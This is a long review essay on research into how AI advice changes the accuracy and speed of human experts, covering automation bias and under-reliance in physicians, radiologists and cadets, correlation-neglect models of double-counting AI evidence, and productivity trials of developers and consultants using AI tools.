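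Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors, so if the errors affected only those three, the gap on them was about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training evidently did not fully protect them from the errors, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

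Like Dratsch's experiment, this trial compared wrong advice with right advice, without an unaided group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial by Qazi's group, did include unaided physicians. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, so the benefit of having the model was clearly large. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher still, so the physicians must have rejected or overlooked a good deal of correct advice. Physicians given flawed advice in the first trial scored 73.3%, but comparing that with the 42.6% doesn't show that flawed advice is better than none. Physicians with sound advice scored over 13 points higher in the first trial than in the second, so the cases, the participants or the marking probably differed.

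A doctor and an AI can make the same mistake independently. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared doctors' diagnoses when they could and couldn't see an AI's suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with difficult conditions. The AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only about half. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was on the screen and 38.8% if it was hidden.

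Most of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore have happened anyway, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the AI. The remaining 17 points might be automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the doctors did better with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

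### Labels that prevent doctors from learning

In most of these experiments, doctors got no feedback on their decisions. In ordinary practice they see whether patients recover, so they might eventually discover that an aid is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had healed. The labels were in fact unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups healed with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% healed with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was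 for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the label led physicians to give fewer patients an effective treatment. The average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. The drug raised the chance of healing by 50 percentage points, so about five more of the "less sensitive" patients would have healed if they had received it as often as the others.

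The physicians had enough information to question the label. They saw about 70% of treated patients heal in both groups, roughly 19 of 27 in the "highly sensitive" group and 12 of 17 in the other. But to judge the drug itself, they also needed to know how patients did without it. Because they acted on the label, they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated and so missed much of that evidence.

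AI does not explain everything in these results. The ratings for the "highly sensitive" group are close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who healed. Perhaps the physicians rated the drug by how many treated patients recovered and gave little thought to the untreated ones. People make this mistake without AI, and Vinas and colleagues had no group without labels, so they cannot say how many physicians would have believed the useless drug worked anyway. The labels do explain why the ratings differed between the two groups of patients, because nothing else distinguished the groups. But Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels they had not attributed to an AI.

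The physicians also knew nothing else about these patients. In practice, a doctor would have a medical history, test results and more than two options. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the participants whether anyone had validated the classification, and they think the participants probably assumed that someone had.

### Rejecting advice that is right

People can also do worse by ignoring good advice, which is called under-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both errors among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

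On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%, counting trials with either right or wrong advice. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. They suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but not for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

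Kahn and colleagues report that rejecting right advice was far more common, at 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. However, these figures seem to include people who identified the aircraft correctly, got advice that agreed and kept their answer. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. That should have removed about half the trials, because there were two possible answers and the advice was randomly right half the time. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, makes about 520 trials in all, and the reported total is 516. If the trials with agreeing advice were left in, we cannot tell from the study which error was more common.

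The cadets were more willing to change their answers when the researchers told them that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5%) than when they said it was still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a response to advice in general.

Kahn and colleagues give an example of under-reliance from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

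Physicians seem willing to accept good advice that contradicts them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered four questions about the patient's care, consulted GPT-4 and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% for those who saw the woman.

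Much of the improvement came on the first question, which only 12% of the physicians initially got right. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most physicians (62%) chose a daily baby aspirin and a stress test within two to three days. The trial randomised the videos but gave every group GPT-4's advice, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the question. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received a written summary describing a subtle abnormality in the patient's heart tracing, which the physicians had to spot themselves.

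The result also depended on which version of ChatGPT the physicians used. When Goh and colleagues repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test within two to three days, which would have confirmed the physicians' most common mistake. A study that looks only for changed answers would miss this kind of harm, because a physician who is told her wrong answer is right has no reason to change it.

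### Why a test full of errors cannot measure net harm

Taib and colleagues needed many software errors in their test set to learn how readers respond to them, so the set gives almost no information about how often readers would meet such errors at work. The software had missed 35% of the cancers in the set. By the break-even calculation, applied to cancers alone, readers would have to catch 17 percentage points more of the cancers the software marked to make up for a 32-point loss on those it missed. If the software missed only 10% of cancers, an improvement of less than 4 points would be enough.

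The 32 points might not carry over to practice either. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at a typical screening, and no patient's treatment depended on the readers' answers. These conditions can make readers more likely to call women back than they would be at work. The software was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, which may have made readers check it more than they would check software that is seldom wrong. To find the net effect, researchers have to follow ordinary patients, as the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening did.

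Some experiments, by contrast, give doctors only correct advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested emergency physicians on detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays, using only images that the AI had read correctly. The researchers acknowledge that their results therefore cannot show whether the doctors would also have followed bad advice.

An experiment that includes both correct and incorrect advice can find benefit and automation bias in the same people. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were cancerous, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but they also abandoned correct estimates for wrong ones after seeing its advice, at a rate of about 7%. Time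 pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

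## How accurate advice can still worsen a decision

In the experiments so far, people did worse with an aid on the cases it got wrong, often because they had stopped checking it or no longer took in what they saw. But even informative advice can make an attentive person less accurate on average if she misjudges how much of it is new to her.

Accurate advice cannot worsen decisions on average for someone who weighs evidence correctly, because extra information never raises her expected loss, which is the average harm from her errors. The optimistic view of assistance relies on this inequality. But to weigh advice correctly, she has to know how often she and the aid make the same mistake, and few people know this about a tool they use at work.

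Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out what an aid does to people who weigh its advice incorrectly. They split its effect into two parts:

reduction in loss from having the aid = marginal value of its information − penalty for misusing it

The marginal value is how much the aid would reduce the loss of a person who weighed everything correctly. The penalty measures how far a person's actual decisions are from the ones that correct weighing would produce. Neither can be negative, and the aid does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value. The equation is exact for squared error and several other common measures of loss, but not all.

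How much an aid improves a decision depends on the person using it as well as on the aid. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Amin and colleagues calculate that a flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI rely on different evidence, flags from both raise it to 83.1%, which might justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

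Now suppose the AI responds to the same shadows on the X-ray as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients. Its flag then adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 6.5%. If she believes the flag is independent of her own reading, she will put the chance at 83.1% and may treat a healthy patient. Her mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on information one already has. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann have demonstrated it in experiments where people combined several sources of information.

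### How much overlap it takes to do harm

Real aids usually repeat some of what a person knows and add something new. To find out when the repetition matters more than the new information, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of small clues about an unknown number, such as the width of a tumour. The person and the aid each have some of the clues and estimate the number by averaging them. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the aid's clues that the person already has, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

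The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, so more precise estimates have smaller random errors. Let *S* be the precision of what the person knows without the aid, including her own clues and what she knew about such cases beforehand (her prior), and let *τ* be the precision of the aid's estimate. Without the aid, her average squared error is 1/*S*. If the aid's errors were independent of hers, she could reduce this to 1/(*S* + *τ*) by weighting each source by its precision.

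A person with correlation neglect uses the same weights even though the two sources share clues. An error in a shared clue then enters her answer twice, once through her own estimate and once through the aid's. In the variance of her answer, the separate errors contribute *S* + *τ* and the shared ones add 2*λτ*, all divided by (*S* + *τ*)²:

loss with the aid = (*S* + (1 + 2*λ*)*τ*) ÷ (*S* + *τ*)²

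The aid does harm if this is greater than 1/*S*. Multiplying out gives *S*² + (1 + 2*λ*)*Sτ* > *S*² + 2*Sτ* + *τ*², which simplifies to:

*τ* < (2*λ* − 1)*S*

If the person already has less than half of the aid's information, the right-hand side is negative, and any aid helps her, however weak. If she has more than half, the aid harms her unless its precision exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues prove the same threshold. It also agrees with their approximation that a very weak aid changes the loss by about (2*λ* − 1)*τ*/*S*², which raises the loss only if the overlap is more than one half. The threshold rises with *S*, so an aid that helps a beginner may harm an expert, who probably also has more of the aid's clues already.

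Suppose a person's prior has a precision of 1 and her own clues have a precision of 3, so *S* is 4. If she already has 80% of the aid's information, the aid harms her if its precision is below 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

| Precision of the aid | Person alone | Aid alone | Person with the aid, ignoring overlap | Person with the aid, weighing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.247 |
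| 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.231 |
| 3.5 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.233 | 0.220 |

To get the figures in the last column, the person subtracts the part of the aid's estimate that she could predict from her own clues. The remainder has a precision of (1 − *λ*)² ÷ (1/*τ* − *λ*²/*h*), where *h* is the precision of her clues, and this precision is added to *S*.

With an aid of precision 1, the marginal value is about 0.003 and the penalty about 0.017, so her loss rises by 0.014. Even if she weighed the advice correctly, she would gain little, because the aid's estimate blends new clues with ones she already has and she cannot fully separate them. If the aid reported only the clues she lacked, her loss would fall to 0.238 without any change in her habits, because the advice really would be independent.

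A better aid can also do more harm than a worse one. In this example, her loss rises as the aid's precision increases to about 0.9, then falls. At a precision of 3, she does better with the aid than either does alone, which is synergy. Above about 3.21, the aid alone does better than she does with it. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly could still do slightly better than the aid alone, with a loss of 0.220 against 0.222 at a precision of 3.5, but double-counting increases her loss by more than her own clues reduce it. If the overlap were above 87.5%, she could not achieve synergy with an aid of any precision.

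Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually do best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This assumes that the AI can keep gaining clues until it has most of the ones the person has. A program that reads only X-rays may never have most of the doctor's clues if the doctor also examines the patient.

They also argue that overlap should stay about the same as AI improves. If an aid draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share that the person already knows stays constant. Developers therefore can't assume that a more accurate aid will repeat less of what people already know. They might do better to train it on what people miss, even if that makes the aid itself less accurate, as the researcher Alex Moehring suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In the example, an aid with a precision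 of 1 would reduce the person's loss to 0.200 if all its information were new to her. The far more accurate aid, with a precision of 3.5 and an overlap of 80%, reduces it only to 0.233.

### Radiologists with an AI that outperformed most of them

The best evidence that professionals double-count an AI's advice comes from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 former patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-rays either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays but had no access to clinical histories.

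Of the radiologists, 159 saw each patient once and worked through the four conditions in random order. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in every condition, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The last two designs let the researchers compare a radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without the AI.

Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on the two abnormalities the study focused on. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate. Their average error with the X-ray alone was 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI raised it by 0.003,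 which is well within the margin of error. Clinical histories, which radiologists normally have but the AI lacked, reduced their error by about 4%, so they could make use of extra information. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

On average, the gains and losses from using the AI nearly cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it rated an abnormality as very unlikely and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped when radiologists would have been unsure on their own, and hurt when they would have been confident that the abnormality was absent.

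Correlation neglect can explain why uncertain AI predictions do harm. Only about 15% of the assessments in the sample were positive by the specialists' standard, so an AI probability of 30% looks like evidence of an abnormality. But if a radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow, she should expect it to have raised the AI's probability too, so a figure of only 30% may be reassuring. If she forgets that the AI's probability already reflects the shadow, she will raise her estimate when she should lower it. On average, the radiologists made this error when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%.

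To test the explanation, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much the AI's probability should have changed the radiologist's judgment in each assessment, given what she already thought, and how much it would have changed her judgment if she had treated it as independent evidence. They then compared her actual error with and without the AI.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI | Change if she had weighed it correctly |
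|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves her the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The AI reduced errors where correlation neglect would do no harm and increased them where that neglect would move the radiologist the wrong way. Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.002, which matches the average effect of roughly zero. If the radiologists had weighed the AI's advice correctly, the total would have been about −0.08, a reduction of roughly a third in their average error, so the AI was informative enough to help them a great deal.

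The researchers also compared several models of how radiologists combined the two sources. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own judgement and weight it at 0.26 and their own judgement at 0.88. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would give both a weight of 1. The radiologists apparently double-counted the AI's evidence and underweighted it at the same time. These errors can occur together because a person can misjudge which direction advice should move their estimate and also respond to it only weakly.

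Of the two mistakes, only double-counting (correlation neglect) can explain the harm. Someone whose only mistake is underweighting the AI adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. If the AI changes her decision, correct weighing would have changed it too, so she never does worse than she would have alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove this, and also that double-counting can do harm in some cases whatever weight a person gives the AI.

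Their preferred model predicts the direction of the changes better than their size. In the group where errors fell by 0.095, it predicts an improvement of only 0.018. They preregistered the experiment but not this part of the analysis.

How the AI compares with the radiologists also depends on the standard used. In one check, the researchers replaced the five specialists' judgement with the average judgement of the other participants who had seen the clinical history. By that standard, the AI was better than only 43% of the radiologists, and access to it increased their average error by 0.008. Both standards come from radiologists who read without AI, which could make the AI's help look worse than it was. If the AI correctly noticed something that radiologists tend to miss, following it would count as an error.

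Using their results for one abnormality, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the AI should read each X-ray. They assigned most cases to the AI alone or a radiologist alone. When the AI predicted with high confidence that the abnormality was absent, it was more accurate alone than with a radiologist. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. If radiologists had weighed the AI's advice correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists with the AI. But 48% of the radiologists did improve on average when they used the AI.

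### Tasks with little overlap

Radiologists and an X-ray program probably share a lot of information because they look at the same image, but a chatbot and its user may share much less. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), the same six researchers who built the overlap model, analysed an existing experiment called ChatBench in their follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B.

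The workers got 61.2% of answers right alone and 82.4% with AI. Kong and colleagues estimate that they already had only about 7% of GPT-4o's information and 13% of Llama's. The workers also gave the AI just 0.285 of the weight it deserved. For yes-or-no questions, the follow-up model implies that an aid can harm people who ignore overlap completely only if:

*λ* > 1 − *β*/2

Here *β* is the weight people give the AI, as a share of the correct weight. With full weight, the limit on overlap is one half, as before. With a weight of 0.285, the limit rises to about 86%, so the model predicts the large benefit. Giving an aid too little weight can protect people from double-counting, but it also wastes good advice. GPT-4o alone got 88.4% of answers right, while workers who used it got 85.1%. In a simulation where workers relied on it more appropriately, the figure rose to 87.7%.

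These results are weak evidence about how common correlation neglect is. Workers did not ignore the overlap completely, but there was too little of it for the researchers to tell how much the workers noticed. The overlap was also estimated indirectly, from how confident each worker was and how often the AI got the same question right in repeated runs, which may be poor measures of what the two knew. If the estimates are right, overlap depends on both the AI and the subject. It differed between the two AIs and ranged from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning.

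People may not combine evidence as any of these models assume. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to estimate the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. Participants could revise each estimate after an AI told them that the person was "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people made the largest revisions when the AI contradicted a confident judgement. The type of model that fitted the radiologists best predicts that confident people will revise their estimates relatively little, and two other rules predicted the revisions more accurately.

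People who were already fairly confident barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them. On average, they stopped responding to an "over 21" verdict once their own estimate was above about 62%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat agreement as further confirmation. However, fewer than half the individual participants clearly showed such a cut-off. Participants also saw only a verdict, whereas the radiologists saw a probability, and people may well respond differently to the two.

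### When people learn or make less effort

All these models describe a person whose habits and knowledge stay the same. But a radiologist who used the same program for years might learn which shadows it reacts to and stop counting them twice. Agarwal and colleagues showed their participants 50 examples of the AI's output before the experiment, but they say that measuring the effects of training and experience would take different or longer studies.

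She might also look less carefully once she has the aid. Gérard Cachon, who studies how firms organise work, told Wharton Human AI Research that motivating people to inspect an AI's output becomes more expensive as the AI improves. In the overlap model, she has fewer clues if she looks less carefully, and the effect on her decision depends on which clues she gives up.

Suppose that the person in the earlier example has an aid with a precision of 2.5, which reduces her loss slightly, from 0.250 to 0.249. She then puts in less effort and misses a third of the clues she used to find. If the aid has all the clues she misses, her loss falls to 0.248 because she double-counts less. If the aid lacks those clues, her loss rises to 0.314, which is worse than the 0.250 she would have had with full effort and no aid.

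## The cost of checking AI output and of using it on the wrong tasks

An AI tool can also slow down careful users, because using it carefully takes time. A programmer who asks an AI to fix a bug has to describe the bug, wait for the code, read it, and repair or discard it if it is wrong. Even if she never accepts a bad line, she may finish later than if she had fixed the bug herself.

Let *T* be the time she would need alone, *c* the time she spends on instructing, waiting and checking, and *p* the chance that the output is usable. If she does the job herself whenever it isn't:

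average time with AI = *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

This is shorter than *T* only if:

*p* > *c*/*T*

Suppose she would need 60 minutes to fix the bug without the AI, because she is new to the project. She spends 5 minutes instructing the AI, 5 waiting and 20 checking the output, so *c* is 30. If the output is usable 60% of the time, she needs 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 54 minutes on average and saves 6. A colleague who knows the project could fix the bug in 40 minutes without the AI. With the same overhead and success rate, the colleague needs 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 minutes on average and loses 6. To break even, the colleague would have to check the output in 14 minutes instead of 20.

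Someone who knew all three quantities in advance would not use the AI on tasks where it would slow her down. A user loses time if she misjudges the quantities, if her employer requires the tool, or if she prefers easier work to faster work. She can also reduce *c* by checking less, but she will then miss more of the AI's errors.

The problem is older than chatbots, and the extra work of checking was already to blame in the 1980 study that Bainbridge cited. She also pointed out that people can follow a computer's decisions in detail only if it uses methods and a pace they can keep up with, and those methods may not be the most efficient. An aid can therefore become harder to check as it becomes more capable.

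### Developers who were slower but felt faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the time directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

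Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether AI was allowed. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 of them with AI allowed. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers did, however, roughly predict which tasks would take longer, as their predictions for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times.

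Developers were also free to ignore the AI, but in the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, they used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. On the optimistic view of AI assistance, the freedom to ignore it should have protected them.

The recordings show where some of the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. By the inequality above, if the output has a 44% chance of being usable, AI saves time only when the overhead is less than 44% of the time the job would take by hand. That condition is hard to meet for people who know their code well, and the slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew better.

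Becker and colleagues could not determine how much other factors contributed. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour of work with AI, so they may have done more than the original task required. Some said that working with AI took less effort. If so, they may have thought the work took less time than it did, or let it take longer because it was less tiring.

Earlier trials had found gains on other kinds of work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which those with AI completed 26% more tasks and less experienced developers gained most. Becker and colleagues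 object that such counts can rise without more work getting done, for instance if people split a job into smaller pieces. The objection doesn't apply to the Google trial, because everyone had the same task.

### What changed with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Neither estimate showed the slowdown found in the first trial, but both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

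METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

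The first trial had some of the same selection problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the second trial to see how much this kind of selection could hide. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, it estimated a speedup of about 20%.

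He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of company records without random assignment. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The researchers measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026. After comparing each developer with their own earlier record and allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers estimated that output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and that the increase grew to about 50% with continued use. The gain was large in newer projects and very small in old ones, which fits METR's first result.

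But the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more of the code than they did. In the inequality, part of *c* had moved from the person who wrote the code to a colleague, and a count of merged changes does not include it. The company did not have to undo or fix more changes than before, so there is no sign yet that quality fell. It is harder to tell from such records what programmers learn, or fail to learn, from code they did not write.

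Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that researchers' effective output at least doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Given these results, current tools probably no longer slow most developers down. The 19% figure is still good evidence about experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025.

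### When correcting the AI takes extra effort

Fixing an error takes time, as finding it does, and the person who fixes it may gain nothing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work affects how many errors people report. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers had to say whether each figure was correct. Half also had to type in the right value whenever they said a figure was wrong.

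The extra work of supplying the right value made workers more reluctant to reject figures. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. The study's abstract presents this reluctance as a cognitive short cut that degrades performance, but these workers judged 68% of the tables correctly, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

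The researchers scored seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. With a more accurate AI, there would be fewer errors to miss and more correct figures to leave alone, so the extra step might well raise accuracy.

The study's other main finding was that workers who were more sceptical of AI and automation missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The study measured these attitudes with a survey that 1,230 of the workers answered a week before the task. Scepticism is useful when four in seven figures are wrong, but it could reduce accuracy with an AI that is nearly always right. Offering a bonus to the most accurate workers made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three correct or three incorrect figures.

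Workers caught far fewer of the errors that were harder to check. They caught 82% of the errors where the AI had garbled the digits and about 77% of those where it had taken a figure from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were on the screen. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the study cannot show whether the workers would have done better by reading the tables themselves.

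### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

People can also end up worse off by giving an AI the wrong task. The best-known demonstration is an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues released in 2023. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

In one assignment, consultants developed a new product and planned its launch. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half of an initial test improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

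In the other assignment, consultants had to answer a brand strategy question using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% got it right. The share fell to 70.6% with GPT-4, and to 60% among those who had also had the introduction. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews that changed the answer.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe AI's abilities as a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that of two tasks that seem equally hard to a person, AI can be capable of one and not the other. GPT-4's analysis read well and its arithmetic was right, so the consultants could not tell from the output whether the task was within its abilities. To discover that it had overlooked something, a consultant had to read the interviews with the spreadsheet in mind, which was most of the assignment. Checking therefore took nearly as much work as doing the task, and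 many consultants apparently neither checked the output nor did the analysis themselves.

Seeing how often an AI fails only partly helps people judge whether it is worth using. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had expected the same success rates for themselves and cared only about the money, they would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Doubts about their own prompts may explain the low bids, but the bids still varied too little with the AI's failure rate. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams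 made no significant difference to the bids.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so its failure on the brand question is weak evidence of what current AI can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also found that performance was still "jagged", with failures at counting objects in an image or recovering from basic mistakes in long jobs. As what AI can do changes, users' knowledge of it goes out of date. Someone who gave up on AI after a bad result in 2023 may be doing work by hand that it could now do well.

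### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

Asking users whether AI helps them is easy, and most organisations find out that way. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Both answers can be sincere, because people may use AI for work they would otherwise not have done. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day has worked much faster, but without AI she might never have thought the chart worth building.

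Even the lower figures may be too high. On two or more questions, seven respondents claimed that value had increased at least tenfold. METR could examine the published work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, in which participants' estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

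The 65% of employees who told Gallup that AI had made them more productive were answering a similar question, and they may be right. METR knows of only one study that compared developers' estimates with measured times for the same people and tasks, its own trial of 16 developers. Nobody has shown how large the gap between estimated and measured times is with the tools of 2026, or in other occupations. To find out whether AI saves its staff time, a company has to time comparable jobs with and without it, include the time anyone spends checking the results, and repeat the measurement when the model changes.

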